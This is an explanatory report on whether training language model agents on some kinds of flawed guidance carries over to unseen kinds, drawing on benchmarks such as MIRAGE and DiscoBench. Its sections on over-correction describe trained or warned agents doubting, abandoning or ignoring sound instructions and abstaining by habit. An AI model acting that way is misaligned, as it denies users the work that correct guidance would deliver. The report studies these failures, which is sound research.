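# Does training on some kinds of flawed instructions make a model robust to other kinds?

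## What the question is and the terms it needs

A language model agent is a large language model connected to an environment, such as a website, a code repository or a simulated kitchen. It reads an observation, chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or reaches its step limit. The agent often also receives advice on how to do the task, such as a manual, a recipe or a list of steps that worked for someone else. Suppose a developer trains a cooking agent on recipes with missing steps, and the agent becomes good at spotting and filling the gaps. A user then gives it a recipe that has every step but one wrong ingredient. None of the recipes in its training had a wrong ingredient. The agent may have learned only to fill gaps, or it may have learned more broadly that a recipe can be wrong and is worth checking against what is in the kitchen.

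The case is made up, but the question comes from Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*. They built MIRAGE, a benchmark that pairs agent tasks in navigation, cooking, gaming and web browsing with deliberately flawed advice, and found that the flaws usually made agents much less successful. They tested only fixed, pretrained models, which received the advice only in the prompt. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that they did no fine-tuning and ask about a model trained on some of the flawed cases: "can a model generalize to other types of imperfection it has not seen?" They also ask whether training only on perfect advice makes a model more fragile, and what sort of written-out reasoning in the training examples would help most.

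The answer matters to anyone who trains agents, because instructions can go wrong in more ways than a developer can list beforehand. If training on a few kinds of flaw makes a model robust to the rest, a modest training set is enough. Otherwise, each kind needs its own data, and the model remains unprepared for the kinds nobody thought of.

### Guidance and task specification

Fu and colleagues keep apart two things that the word "instruction" runs together. The task specification is the statement of what the agent should achieve. Guidance is auxiliary advice on how to achieve it. In their notation the agent's action at step $t$ is

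$$a_t = \pi(o_t, \text{goal}, \text{guide}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $o_t$ the latest observation. The goal stays clear and constant in every MIRAGE task. Only the guide changes, or the world that the guide describes.

Every task also stays solvable. When roadworks block the recommended route, another route exists, and when the guide gives a wrong recipe for crafting a weapon, the agent can look up the valid recipes at any time. Giving up therefore counts as failure. The right response to flawed guidance is to work around it by noticing that something does not fit, looking for evidence in the environment, and carrying on towards the same goal.

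An agent may be unable to work around a flawed task specification. In one extra experiment, Fu and colleagues had a customer say only "I want sushi" in a setting with several sushi recipes. Nothing in the kitchen shows which one the customer means, so they gave the agent an additional action for questioning a simulated customer. Other benchmarks focus on this situation. *Learning to Ask* (2024) tests tool-using agents on unclear requests and proposes a method for getting the model to ask for clarification when it is uncertain. *DRIFT-BENCH* covers missing parameters, false presuppositions and ambiguous expressions, and follows the agent through several turns of clarification. Sometimes there is nobody to ask, as with a mathematics problem that omits a quantity needed to solve it. The right response is then abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer because the question does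 not determine one.

Flawed guidance tends to call for a workaround and a flawed specification for a question, but not always. In an *AgentPerturb* task about a corporate acquisition, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) deleted the acquirer's own trading multiple from the notes that the agent carried over from earlier work. The goal was unchanged, but the requested valuation had no determinate answer without that figure, and the benchmark required the agent to ask for it.

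*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 exchanges between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the initial instructions omitted requirements that later turned out to be necessary. However, an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful follow-up requirements from the project itself. The right response therefore depends on whether the agent can find the missing information without asking the user. Rewarding an agent for continuing and rewarding it for stopping to ask build different habits, so a model could improve at one while getting worse at the other.

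### Four kinds of flaw

In this report, a kind of flaw is a class of defects defined by how they are made. Fu and colleagues create four kinds, each by starting with guidance that is good enough to complete the task and making one specific change to either the text or the environment.

| Kind | How the experimenter makes it | Example | Nearest everyday word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Removes a key step or piece of information | A shopping guide skips opening the product page before adding the product to the cart | Partial |
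| Incorrect | Alters a fact or a procedure | A crafting recipe yields no valid weapon | Wrong |
| Underspecified | Merges steps or makes them vague | "Get the necessary ingredients" replaces a list of places and quantities | Vague, sometimes ambiguous |
| Misaligned | Changes the environment so that sound guidance no longer fits | The guide describes summer landmarks, and the agent travels in winter | Out of date |

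"Ambiguous" fits the scheme badly. A recipe line that can be read two ways counts as underspecified guidance, but the sushi order is ambiguous about the goal, so it falls outside the four kinds.

The scheme classes guidance that conflicts with the world as incorrect or misaligned, but it has no class for contradictory guidance, such as a guide whose third line conflicts with its seventh. Xu and colleagues include inconsistent content in their definition of incorrect information, but they don't give contradiction a separate category either. The omission is awkward because contradictions in guidance differ from contradictions in goals. Someone following a recipe with two conflicting lines may be able to tell which is right from what is in the kitchen, but no amount of exploration will satisfy a user who demands two things that exclude each other.

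Defining kinds of flaw by how they are made lets the experimenter classify them clearly, but different kinds may still look the same to the agent. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may mistake a skipped step for an error or a change in the world. Their materials contain closer overlaps. One version of the incorrect crafting recipe only lacks a required component, which appears to be an omission. In the web tasks, a guide that refers to a link called "All Orders" when the page has "Orders" counts as incorrect. In the game, a guide that refers to "Fire Essence" when the item is called "Fire Residue" counts as misaligned. In both cases, the name in the guide does not exactly match anything the agent sees. A developer who trained an agent on the game example and tested it on the web example could report success on a new kind of flaw, even though the agent had practised almost exactly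 the skill being tested.

Xu and colleagues classify flaws differently. They combine three types of defect (missing, redundant and incorrect) with four locations to get twelve families. The locations are the user's request, the procedure, the context carried over from earlier, and the description of the tools. Families that shared a location were more alike in which tasks they harmed than families that shared only a type. The study tested existing models without training them on flaws, so it cannot show where training would carry over. But it suggests that a missing step and a wrong step in the same procedure may be more alike than a wrong step in a procedure and a wrong description of a tool. How new a flaw is to a model may therefore depend on its location as well as its type.

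### Training, controls and held-out kinds

Two training methods recur in the evidence. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further to imitate example responses. For agents, the examples are usually whole sequences of actions. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes how a stronger model often produces these sequences by working in the environment first. The paper also warns that additional training can encourage a model to rely on surface patterns. For instance, the cooking agent might learn that a jump in the step numbers signals a missing step, which would not help it notice a wrong ingredient.

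In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, without being given an example answer, and receives a reward based on how they turn out. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first observation to the end of the task.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, applied both methods to flawed guidance. They gave models workflows, meaning lists of intermediate goals, and trained only on workflows that were plausible but misleading. Their SFT minimised

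$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(\tau^+(x) \mid x, W^B(x)\right)\right],$$

where $x$ is a task, $W^B(x)$ a bad workflow for it, and $\tau^+(x)$ an attempt known to have succeeded. Lowering this quantity makes the successful attempt more probable even when the bad workflow stands in the prompt. The RL stage that followed maximised the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(x,\tau)]$ over the model's own rollouts $\tau$, again with bad workflows in the prompt. The reward depended on the outcome alone, never on whether the model had followed the workflow.

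The RL algorithm samples a group of rollouts for the same input and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in four succeeds, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, the success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and training shifts probability towards the success. If all four fail, their rewards are identical and give no training signal, so Wang and colleagues discard the group. A flaw that makes every rollout fail therefore contributes nothing to this kind of training.

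Neither objective determines how the model treats a good workflow. Wang and colleagues point out that a model which judges workflows on their merits and a model which ignores them all can reach the same SFT loss. The danger is over-correction, which means doubting, refusing or departing from a sound instruction. It appeared in their results on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Before training, bad workflows lowered the model's score by 20.0 percentage points and good ones raised it by 13.3. After SFT, bad workflows lowered the score by only 6.7 points, but good ones now lowered it by 3.3, equivalent to one problem. After RL, good workflows raised the score by 6.7 points, but bad ones lowered it by 16.7. These figures are rough because the test is so small, but robustness to bad advice and willingness to use good advice do seem to have traded off.

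In the same experiment, SFT also raised scores when the models were given no workflow, from 66.7% to 73.3% on AIME and from 25.2% to 30.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The models had become better at the tasks themselves, and a model that is better at a task will often do better with bad advice too. A comparison with the untrained model therefore can't separate this general improvement from robustness gained by training on flawed instructions. That requires a clean-tuned control, which is the same model trained for the same number of steps on the same tasks, but with unflawed instructions. Only an advantage over that control counts as an effect of the flaws in the training data.

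A seen kind of flaw appears in the training data, while a held-out kind is used only for testing. Transfer means improvement on a held-out kind that is due to training on the seen kinds. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test for transfer in *AgentRobustBench*, although the errors they study are mostly in requests and tools rather than in guidance. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 16 types of disturbance, such as typing errors and duplicate tool names, and held out six types of runtime failure, such as timeouts and malformed replies. They compared it with a publicly released model trained from the same base with the same recipe on clean data, which comes close to a clean-tuned control.

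Measured against that design, the tests by Wang and colleagues come close to Fu and colleagues' question but don't settle it. They included partial workflows, in which good steps simply stop, a reasonable example of incomplete guidance. But these workflows did little harm to the untrained models, which scored 81.1% on AIME with partial workflows and 80.0% with full ones, and 32.7% against 35.6% on WebShop. With so little harm to reduce, the comparison could not have shown much transfer from training on misleading workflows, even if the model had learned something general.

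### Three senses of generalisation

Researchers use "generalisation" for at least three things relevant here. The most familiar is generalisation to new tasks. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, from early work on instruction fine-tuning (SFT on pairs of instructions and responses). The researchers gathered 62 datasets, trained models on all but those for one type of task, such as translation, and tested them on that type. Performance on the new type improved, though apparently not for small models, perhaps because the training tasks had used up their capacity. This kind of test uses sound instructions and varies the type of task.

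Generalisation to new wordings is narrower. A robust model gives the same result when a user rephrases a request, so Zhou and colleagues include rephrased requests among their disturbances. A paraphrase doesn't omit or misstate anything, so a model can handle paraphrases perfectly and still follow incorrect instructions exactly.

The question here concerns the third sense, generalisation to new kinds of flaw, which experiments do not always separate from the other two. For example, *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose user queries, tool sets and interaction dynamics all shift, and a single score under such conditions cannot show which shift did the harm. Even in MIRAGE, some flaws are close to rewording. One of the underspecified variants turns a formal command to click the element labelled "Orders" into "Click on the Orders link",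 which loses very little information. An agent that trained on skipped steps and then did well on this variant might only be tolerant of informal English.

A test of the third sense with the cooking agent would keep the dishes and recipe style from training and change only the defect, from a missing step to a wrong ingredient. For comparison, a second agent, trained for just as long on sound recipes, would have to cook from the same faulty recipes.

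## How much each kind of flaw hurts agents not trained on flaws

A test of transfer needs flaws that hurt performance without making every attempt fail, so its designer must first know how much each kind hurts a model not trained on flaws. The most detailed measurements come from MIRAGE, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues.

### How MIRAGE turns a good guide into a flawed one

In each of MIRAGE's three simulated domains, a program builds a world with a known solution and writes that solution out as advice. In navigation, the agent crosses a 12 × 12 grid of roads, trees and houses while seeing only the nine tiles around it. The program finds the shortest route by breadth-first search, then describes that route by counting tiles, counting turnings or naming landmarks.

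To build the game, the program picks a final boss, chooses a weapon that beats it, and scatters the materials for that weapon over six levels. A planner checks that the agent can carry everything it needs, and the guide lists what to collect on each level. In cooking, the guide is a recipe and a list of where to find the ingredients.

The experimenters then alter either the guide or the world. They add or subtract one from some tile counts, delete the advice for whole levels of the game, or replace a valid crafting recipe with an invalid one. Or they leave the guide unchanged and close a road, turn summer into winter, or remove a crop from the farm.

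Unlike editing the guide, changing the world could destroy the original solution, so after closing a road the program checks for another route. If there is none, it moves the roadworks or redraws the map. When a crop disappears from the farm, the program stocks it somewhere else. Fu and colleagues also add clues. Characters may explain that an item has a different local name, and directions with wrong counts also mention landmarks that show where to turn. An agent can still fail a solvable task, because the game sets its starting health to what the best plan requires plus a small margin. If the agent discovers a flaw after a wasted fight, it may already be too weak to win.

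For the web tasks, the researchers completed 450 themselves in WebArena, a set of working websites built for testing agents, and turned their actions into step-by-step guides. They damaged these guides by dropping a step, rewriting the steps in casual language, merging steps on the same page, or relabelling up to three page elements. In a fifth condition, the guide stayed the same, but the page took two to five steps to show the result of an action.

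### Results in the simulated domains

The table gives success rates for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and for people. The model used ReAct prompting, in which it alternates written reasoning with actions. Fu and colleagues report using 100 tasks per condition, ten for each of ten random seeds. A dash means they did not test the combination.

| Guidance | Navigation: model | Navigation: people | Cooking: model | Cooking: people | Game: model | Game: people |
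|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85% | 96% | 98% | 89% | 70% | 61% |
| Incomplete | – | – | 96% | 78% | 48% | 67% |
| Incorrect | 72% | 72% | – | – | 12% | 44% |
| Underspecified | – | – | 94% | 100% | 52% | 83% |
| Misaligned | 65% | 78% | 91% | 100% | 42% | 78% |
| None | 30% | 44% | – | – | 16% | 33% |

Flawed guidance hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini in the kitchen. In the game, one invalid crafting recipe cut its success rate from 70% to 12%, which is close to the 16% it scored with no guide (the standard errors are 5.8 and 8.1 points). The wrong recipe therefore seems to have removed the whole benefit of the guide. The other four models did better with the wrong recipe than with no guide. Qwen-3-235B, for example, scored 69% with perfect guidance, 26% with the wrong recipe and 8% with no guide.

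The wrong recipe probably lowers success so much because everything else in the game depends on the weapon. The agent usually failed even though it could look up the valid recipes. Success with the wrong recipe stayed at 12% even under Reflexion, a method that lets the agent write down what went wrong and try again, up to three attempts in all.

The effect also varies widely within a kind of flaw, which the averages in the table don't show. With landmark-based directions, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 90% of the time in both summer and winter, so the seasonal mismatch did not lower its success. With directions based on turnings, pedestrians and colour-changing lamps lowered its success from 64% to 46%. Both cases count as misaligned guidance. The seven misaligned variants of navigation in the appendix average 75%, not the 65% in the summary, so misalignment may have lowered success by 10 points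 rather than the 20 implied by the table. Guides with the wrong number of turnings did better than correct ones, at 76% against 64%. The landmarks added to the flawed guides may explain this, because they gave the agent information that the correct guides lacked.

The human scores come from five people who tried a subset of the tasks. In the game, they did better with vague guidance than with perfect guidance, and Fu and colleagues suggest that flawed advice may make people more attentive. However, every human score in the game matches a whole number of successes out of 18. If there were only 18 attempts per condition, the difference between 61% and 83% is four successes. People did worse in the game than with perfect guidance only when the guidance was incorrect. Incorrect guidance also lowered their success in navigation by 24 points.

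### Results on websites

Incorrect guidance did the least harm on the web tasks. These are the success rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with standard errors of three to five points.

| Guidance | Forum (Reddit) | Shop | Shop administration | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 86.7% | 62.1% | 43.8% | 57.3% |
| Incomplete: one step dropped | 37.1% | 38.6% | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| Underspecified: casual wording | 35.2% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
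| Underspecified: merged steps | 41.0% | 42.9% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| Incorrect: relabelled elements | 56.2% | 53.6% | 35.7% | 40.6% |
| Misaligned: delayed page | 35.2% | 37.1% | 18.8% | 30.2% |
| None | 11.4% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 26.0% |

The order differs from the game's because "incorrect" means something much milder here. A slightly wrong label still points to the right place, whereas the game's invalid recipe yields no weapon. When a page is delayed, an agent still sees the old page after a successful click and can wrongly conclude that the click failed.

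More surprisingly, casual wording lowered performance on the forum by 51 points, slightly more than dropping a step did. The original guides quote the exact label of each element and, where several links share a name, describe what is next to the right one. A casual rewrite can lose those details, so the agent may have relied more on precise labels than on understanding the plan.

In another experiment on the forum, Fu and colleagues randomly removed a quarter, half or all of the guide's steps. Success fell sharply as more steps were removed, and with half of them gone it was sometimes lower than with no guide. So the severity of a flaw matters as well as its kind. A transfer experiment that trained on guides with one missing step and tested on guides with many false steps would change both the kind of flaw and its severity.

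### Noticing a flaw and repairing it

Fu and colleagues sorted GPT-4.1-mini's failures in the simulated domains by whether the agent missed the flaw, noticed it but could not repair it, was misled by it, or made a general mistake. With altered navigation guides, the agent missed the flaw in about three-quarters of its failures. In the game, altered guides more often misled it. These shares are rough because it is hard to distinguish missing a flaw from being misled by it.

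Two examples show the difference between noticing a flaw and repairing it. In the first, the guide tells the agent to turn left at a group of green firs and red bushes. The agent arrives in winter, remarks that the firs and bushes have snow on them, and walks on in search of the scenery in the guide. In the second, the guide sends the agent to the farm for corn, which is not ripe. The agent then finds corn in the store but refuses to buy it, reasoning that the guide said to get it from the farm, and goes home without any.

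To test whether a warning would be enough, Fu and colleagues told the agent what sort of flaw to expect and showed it an example of recovery. They repeated the test with five different examples, in case a single one gave an unusual result.

| Task | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, ingredients lost from storage | 48% | 60% |
| Cooking, perfect guidance | 65% | 58% |
| Navigation, wrong tile counts | 22% | 16% |
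| Navigation, roadworks | 8% | 6% |
| Navigation, correct tile counts | 90% | 90% |
| Navigation, landmarks described in the wrong season | 33% | 30% |
| Navigation, correct landmarks | 46% | 43% |

The warning helped when ingredients had gone missing from the kitchen, because an alert agent can fetch more. It did not help with wrong tile counts, because it did not give the agent the right ones. It hurt when the recipe was perfect, because the agent doubted correct instructions and took unnecessary detours. The baselines are far below the main results, in which GPT-4.1-mini scored 96% with storage loss, so only comparisons within this experiment are meaningful. The small changes in navigation could be due to chance.

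Seeing an example helped more when the goal was ambiguous. In the sushi experiment, agents succeeded on 37% of ambiguous orders, against 64% of orders that named the dish. An agent that had seen an example of asking the customer succeeded on 54% of the ambiguous orders.

An agent trained on a few kinds of flaw might learn to expect that guides can be wrong, much as if it had been given the warning. This should help with new kinds of flaw whose remedy is easy to find, but it would not teach the agent to find a route after losing count of the tiles. It might also make the agent worse at following sound advice.

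### Why different kinds can look alike

Different kinds of flaw can produce the same symptom, in this case an agent in a field with no corn to pick. In MIRAGE, the corn became unavailable after the program wrote the guide, so the guide was misaligned. It would have been incorrect if it had named the wrong place from the start, and incomplete if it had left out an instruction to wait for the corn to ripen.

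Flaws that look similar to the agent can also require different responses. Suppose the guide tells the agent to walk three tiles and turn, and the agent ends up one tile short of the turning. It should wait and step forward again if a pedestrian blocked its last move, but trust the landmark if the guide gave the wrong count. An agent that has practised only with pedestrians might learn to always finish the count, even when the count is wrong.

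Whether the environment reveals a flaw may therefore matter more than how the experimenter made it. Xu and colleagues found that for Hunyuan-3-High, a Tencent model, rewriting a tool's description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. Calling a tool that no longer exists produces an error, but a tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood the tool.

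### Newer models

Newer and more capable models than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini are still vulnerable to flaws. Xu and colleagues tested ten models from 2026 on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, flaws lowered the average score from 70.3% to 55.0%. On Toolathlon, which covers work across software applications, they lowered it from 25.0% to 18.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 85.5% to 80.6% on APEX-Agents, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell from 81.0% to 68.2%. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

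The most damaging flaw again depended on the environment. On APEX-Agents, incorrect procedures hurt agents slightly more than several other flaws did. On Toolathlon, information missing from the user's request hurt them far more than any other flaw. So even with newer models, a score on one kind of flaw in one environment is little help in predicting which kind will be hardest elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that wrong guidance can be worse than none. They tested three 2026 models on mathematics, coding, web search and tool use. In all twelve combinations of model and task, the model did worse with a misleading workflow than with no workflow. The largest drop was for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in mathematics, from 76.7% to 33.3%. Partial workflows were again mostly harmless. In ten of the twelve combinations, the model did at least as well with them as with no workflow.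 However, the misleading workflows are misleading from the first step to the last, so they contain more error than one bad recipe.

### When the question itself is flawed

The order changes again when the flaw lies in the task specification. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, present DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions that an agent answers by searching the web. The questions contain 463 deliberate ambiguities, and the agent can ask a simulated user for help. The benchmark has four types:

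| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 176 | A studio's award-winning game, when two of its games have won awards |
| Factual inaccuracy | 125 | A country known by an invented nickname |
| Version | 109 | A footballer's appearance as a substitute in March or April, when he made two |
| Criteria | 53 | A city among the top three for beer festivals, without saying whether in China or the world |

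Models often detected factual inaccuracies more easily than ambiguities about entities or criteria, especially mid-performing models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The strongest models were more even across types. Tao and colleagues suggest that a false statement tends to conflict with the search results, so the agent can notice that something is wrong. For example, a search for the invented nickname finds no country. When the request is ambiguous, as with the award-winning game, an agent that stops after finding one match has no reason to suspect a second.

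This is compatible with the harm that incorrect guidance did in MIRAGE's game. DiscoBench's comparison by type measures whether the agent asks about the flaw, while MIRAGE measures whether it finishes the task. In DiscoBench, the agent can't proceed on a false statement, so it has reason to stop, and the user then supplies the correction. In MIRAGE, false advice gives the agent a specific wrong action, and the agent has to find the right one by itself. Vagueness in a guide is often harmless because the goal remains clear and the agent can fill the gaps with general knowledge, but it can't use general knowledge to work out which game a DiscoBench user had in mind.

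DiscoBench also includes a counterpart to the warning test, in which the prompt mentioned possible ambiguity and encouraged questions. Across ten models, this raised the average F1 score for detection, which combines how many ambiguities an agent catches with how many of its questions are justified, from 45.3% to 64.9%. Final accuracy rose much less, from 28.6% to 33.7%, and for Claude Opus 4.7 it fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%. As in MIRAGE, making agents more alert did not reliably improve their success. DiscoBench did not test the warning on unambiguous questions, so its results don't show whether the warning makes agents worse at those.

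Some agents seem to find evidence of ambiguity but not act on it. At the ambiguous points that nine models all reached, agents that searched and then asked the user got past them 93.4% of the time. Agents that guessed after at most three searches succeeded 56.5% of the time, and those that guessed after more searches succeeded 51.9% of the time. The agents chose when to ask, so part of the difference may reflect which points were easier. But many of the agents that guessed had probably found several candidates through repeated searching, and they picked one anyway.

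An earlier study of programming, *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025), includes contradiction, which MIRAGE leaves out. It used GPT-4 to rewrite the task descriptions in two standard sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, so that they were incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers checked the rewrites. Seven models then wrote code from the flawed descriptions, and the code counted as correct if it passed the original tests.

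On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the problems from the original descriptions, 45.1% from incomplete ones, 34.8% from ambiguous ones and 6.7% from contradictory ones. No model solved more than 9.1% of the contradictory versions. The differences between kinds of flaw were less clear on MBPP. GPT-4 fell from 38.6% on the original descriptions to 10.4% on incomplete ones, 15.6% on ambiguous ones and 8.4% on contradictory ones, while the smaller DeepSeek model scored between 26.7% and 28.0% on all three kinds of flaw. Most of the faulty programs ran without an error. For contradictory HumanEval descriptions, 89% of GPT-4's programs ran and gave wrong results.

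Larbi and colleagues separately asked the models to name the flaw in a description. Most models found contradictions easiest to identify and ambiguities hardest, which fits the DiscoBench result that open conflicts are easier to spot. Yet contradictions also hurt coding performance on HumanEval the most.

Those low scores overstate the models' weakness, though. A contradictory description may call for two incompatible results, and the original tests accept only one. A model that produces the other result fails, and it can't ask which one the user meant. Training could teach a model to object to such a description, but objecting would earn no credit on a benchmark that scores only finished code.

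### Has anyone trained on MIRAGE?

As of October 2026, no published work appears to fine-tune a model on MIRAGE and test it on held-out kinds of flaw. Xu and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that agents often work from unreliable information, but their study evaluates existing models.

The training experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to the question that Fu and colleagues asked, although it uses Wang and colleagues' own workflows. They also tested their trained models, without further training, on advice from other models and on stored memories, some of them corrupted. They report more useful corrections between models and more frequent checking of corrupted records. These results are encouraging, but the tests mostly cover misleading information in a new place. Testing a held-out kind of flaw, such as a vague or incomplete memory, would match the question more closely.

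MIRAGE's simulated domains can generate as many training tasks as a developer wants, but some small models navigate poorly even with perfect guidance. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 14% of the time, and two models with about 3 billion parameters succeeded 5% and 0% of the time. A small model like these would first have to learn to navigate, so a control fine-tuned on unflawed guidance is essential.

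## How transfer could arise and how to test for it

If the cooking agent trained on recipes with missing steps does better than its clean-tuned control on new recipes with missing steps, the training has worked, but the result doesn't show what the agent learned. At least four lessons could produce the same improvement, and they lead to different predictions about how the agent will handle a recipe with a wrong ingredient and a recipe with nothing wrong.

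### What an agent could learn from flawed instructions

The most useful thing an agent could learn from training on flawed instructions would be to check any instructions against evidence. An agent following a recipe, for example, would compare each line with what it knows about the dish and what it finds in the kitchen, and trust that evidence over the recipe when they disagree. If it learned to do this from recipes with missing steps, it should also catch wrong ingredients, because the same check applies to both. It would still miss errors that leave no evidence, such as a false description of a tool that still runs. It may also lack the skill to fix the errors it catches.

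The agent could instead learn a habit, meaning a response it gives without examining the case. A model trained on maths problems with a missing quantity might learn to abstain whenever a problem looks odd. It would then do well on problems with contradictory conditions, where abstaining is also right. The same habit would fail in MIRAGE, where every task has a solution. Ignoring all guidance is also a habit, and an experimenter could mistake it for robustness because flaws in a guide cannot harm an agent that never uses the guide.

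Training on damaged text could teach a model to tolerate noise. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned code-writing models on prompts with typing errors, inserted synonyms and changed tenses. They expected the models to learn that such changes don't affect the task. This skill should carry over to other damage that leaves the meaning recoverable. It won't help with a recipe in perfect English that lists salt where the dish needs sugar, because the mistake is in the content rather than the wording.

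Or the model could learn only the cues that give away the training flaws, such as a jump in the step numbers, and then nothing would transfer. For example, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 categories. Some networks saw pictures with a random amount added to each pixel, and others saw pictures with random pixels turned black or white. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but a network trained on one could exceed 70% accuracy on it and still score close to chance on the other. So a model can score well on a trained flaw by learning something that doesn't help with a very similar one. A language model may not fail in the same way, because it starts with far broader training than these networks had.

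| What training taught | Performance on a held-out kind of flaw | Performance on sound instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Checking instructions against evidence | Improves where there is evidence of the flaw and the model can make the repair | Unchanged, apart from the time spent checking |
| A habit, such as abstaining | Improves only where that response is right | Worse, through over-correction |
| Tolerance of noise | Improves if the new flaw is similar noise | Unchanged |
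| Cues specific to the training flaws | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless a cue appears by chance |

Testing a model on a held-out flaw isn't enough to tell whether it learned to check instructions or learned a habitual response, because either would improve its score when that response happens to be right. Testing it on sound instructions helps, as does testing it on a held-out flaw that calls for a different response. A model may also learn some of both. It might check recipes fairly well but still ask too many questions, and its average score would hide both effects.

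### Why variety in training might matter

Training on several kinds of flaws should make narrow lessons less useful. If every flaw in the training set is a missing step, a model can find them all by checking for a jump in the step numbers, but that check would miss wrong ingredients and vague quantities. Two controlled studies support the general idea, although they predate the current generation of agents and neither used flawed instructions.

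Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent that moved around a simulated room containing two objects. The agent learned to follow instructions to find each object in the set, but learned negated instructions, such as finding something that is not a box, for only some of them. They then tested it on negated instructions about the remaining objects, where choosing at random would succeed half the time.

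| Objects in negated training instructions | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With only six objects in training, the agent followed its training instructions perfectly but generalised worst, scoring below chance on new instructions. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat "not a box" as a name for the other training objects. That interpretation doesn't help with an object outside the training list, and the word for that object may have led the agent to the very object it was supposed to avoid.

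The agent's surroundings also affected how well it generalised. In another task, the agent had to put objects on a bed, including some it had only learned to lift. It succeeded with those objects 40% of the time in a flat grid seen from above, 60% when the view of the grid was centred on the agent, and 63% in a three-dimensional room. All three versions reached at least 93% in training. An experiment on flawed guidance in a very simple simulator might therefore underestimate how well the same training would transfer in a richer one.

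However, Hill and colleagues tested a familiar operation on new objects. The equivalent for the cooking agent would be training on missing steps in many dishes and testing on missing steps in a new dish, so the kind of flaw would be the same in training and testing.

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, came closer to testing a new kind. They trained small language models from scratch on inputs that each contained a rule, "replace x with y", and a string of letters to apply it to. With the training set fixed at a million examples, models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply unseen rules. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared in only a handful of examples.

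They then restricted the training rules to narrow classes. In one class, the letter sequences in the rules repeated each character, as in "aaabbbccc". Another repeated whole patterns, as in "abcabc", and a third mirrored them, as in "abccbaabc". Models trained on a single class could apply new rules from that class but scored zero on less restricted rules. Combining repeated characters with repeated patterns did not help, but combining all three classes did, provided the training set contained more than 500 rules.

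So a model may need several kinds of example before it generalises at all, and tests with one or two kinds could miss an effect that appears with three. But the pair that failed didn't include the mirrored class, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the number of kinds mattered or the mirrored class supplied something the other two lacked.

Zhang and colleagues also found a clear example of a habit. In one version of the task, some rules did not apply to the given string, and the right answer was then to return the string unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged, so they would have scored perfectly on a test containing only such cases. Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model, behaved similarly when fine-tuned on few instructions in a harder version of the task.

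In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models can satisfy types of constraint they were not trained on. They wrote 29 new types of constraint for training and 58 others for a test called IFBench. A typical test constraint requires two statements for every question in the response. Small programs check whether a response obeys each constraint, and the same kind of check provides the reward for RL. They trained a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the 29 training constraints and the 25 from an older benchmark, IFEval. The model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Larger and more varied sets of training constraints generalised better.

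Pyatkin and colleagues also left out one category of constraint at a time. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter case or format constraints made almost no difference. The model may have learned about case and format from the other categories, but it also had less left to learn about them. Before this training, it already satisfied 82.9% of the case constraints and 94.2% of the format constraints, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints. A test of transfer has to allow for these differences in starting scores.

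### Measuring transfer as a share

To find out whether training transfers to a kind of flaw $j$, an experimenter can train a model on a set $S$ of other kinds and test it on $j$. Write $R_j(S)$ for that model's success rate on tasks with flaw $j$. Two more models provide the scale. One is the clean-tuned control, with success rate $R_j(\text{clean})$, and the other trained on $S$ and $j$ together. The transfer share is

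$$T_j(S) = \frac{R_j(S) - R_j(\text{clean})}{R_j(S \cup \{j\}) - R_j(\text{clean})}.$$

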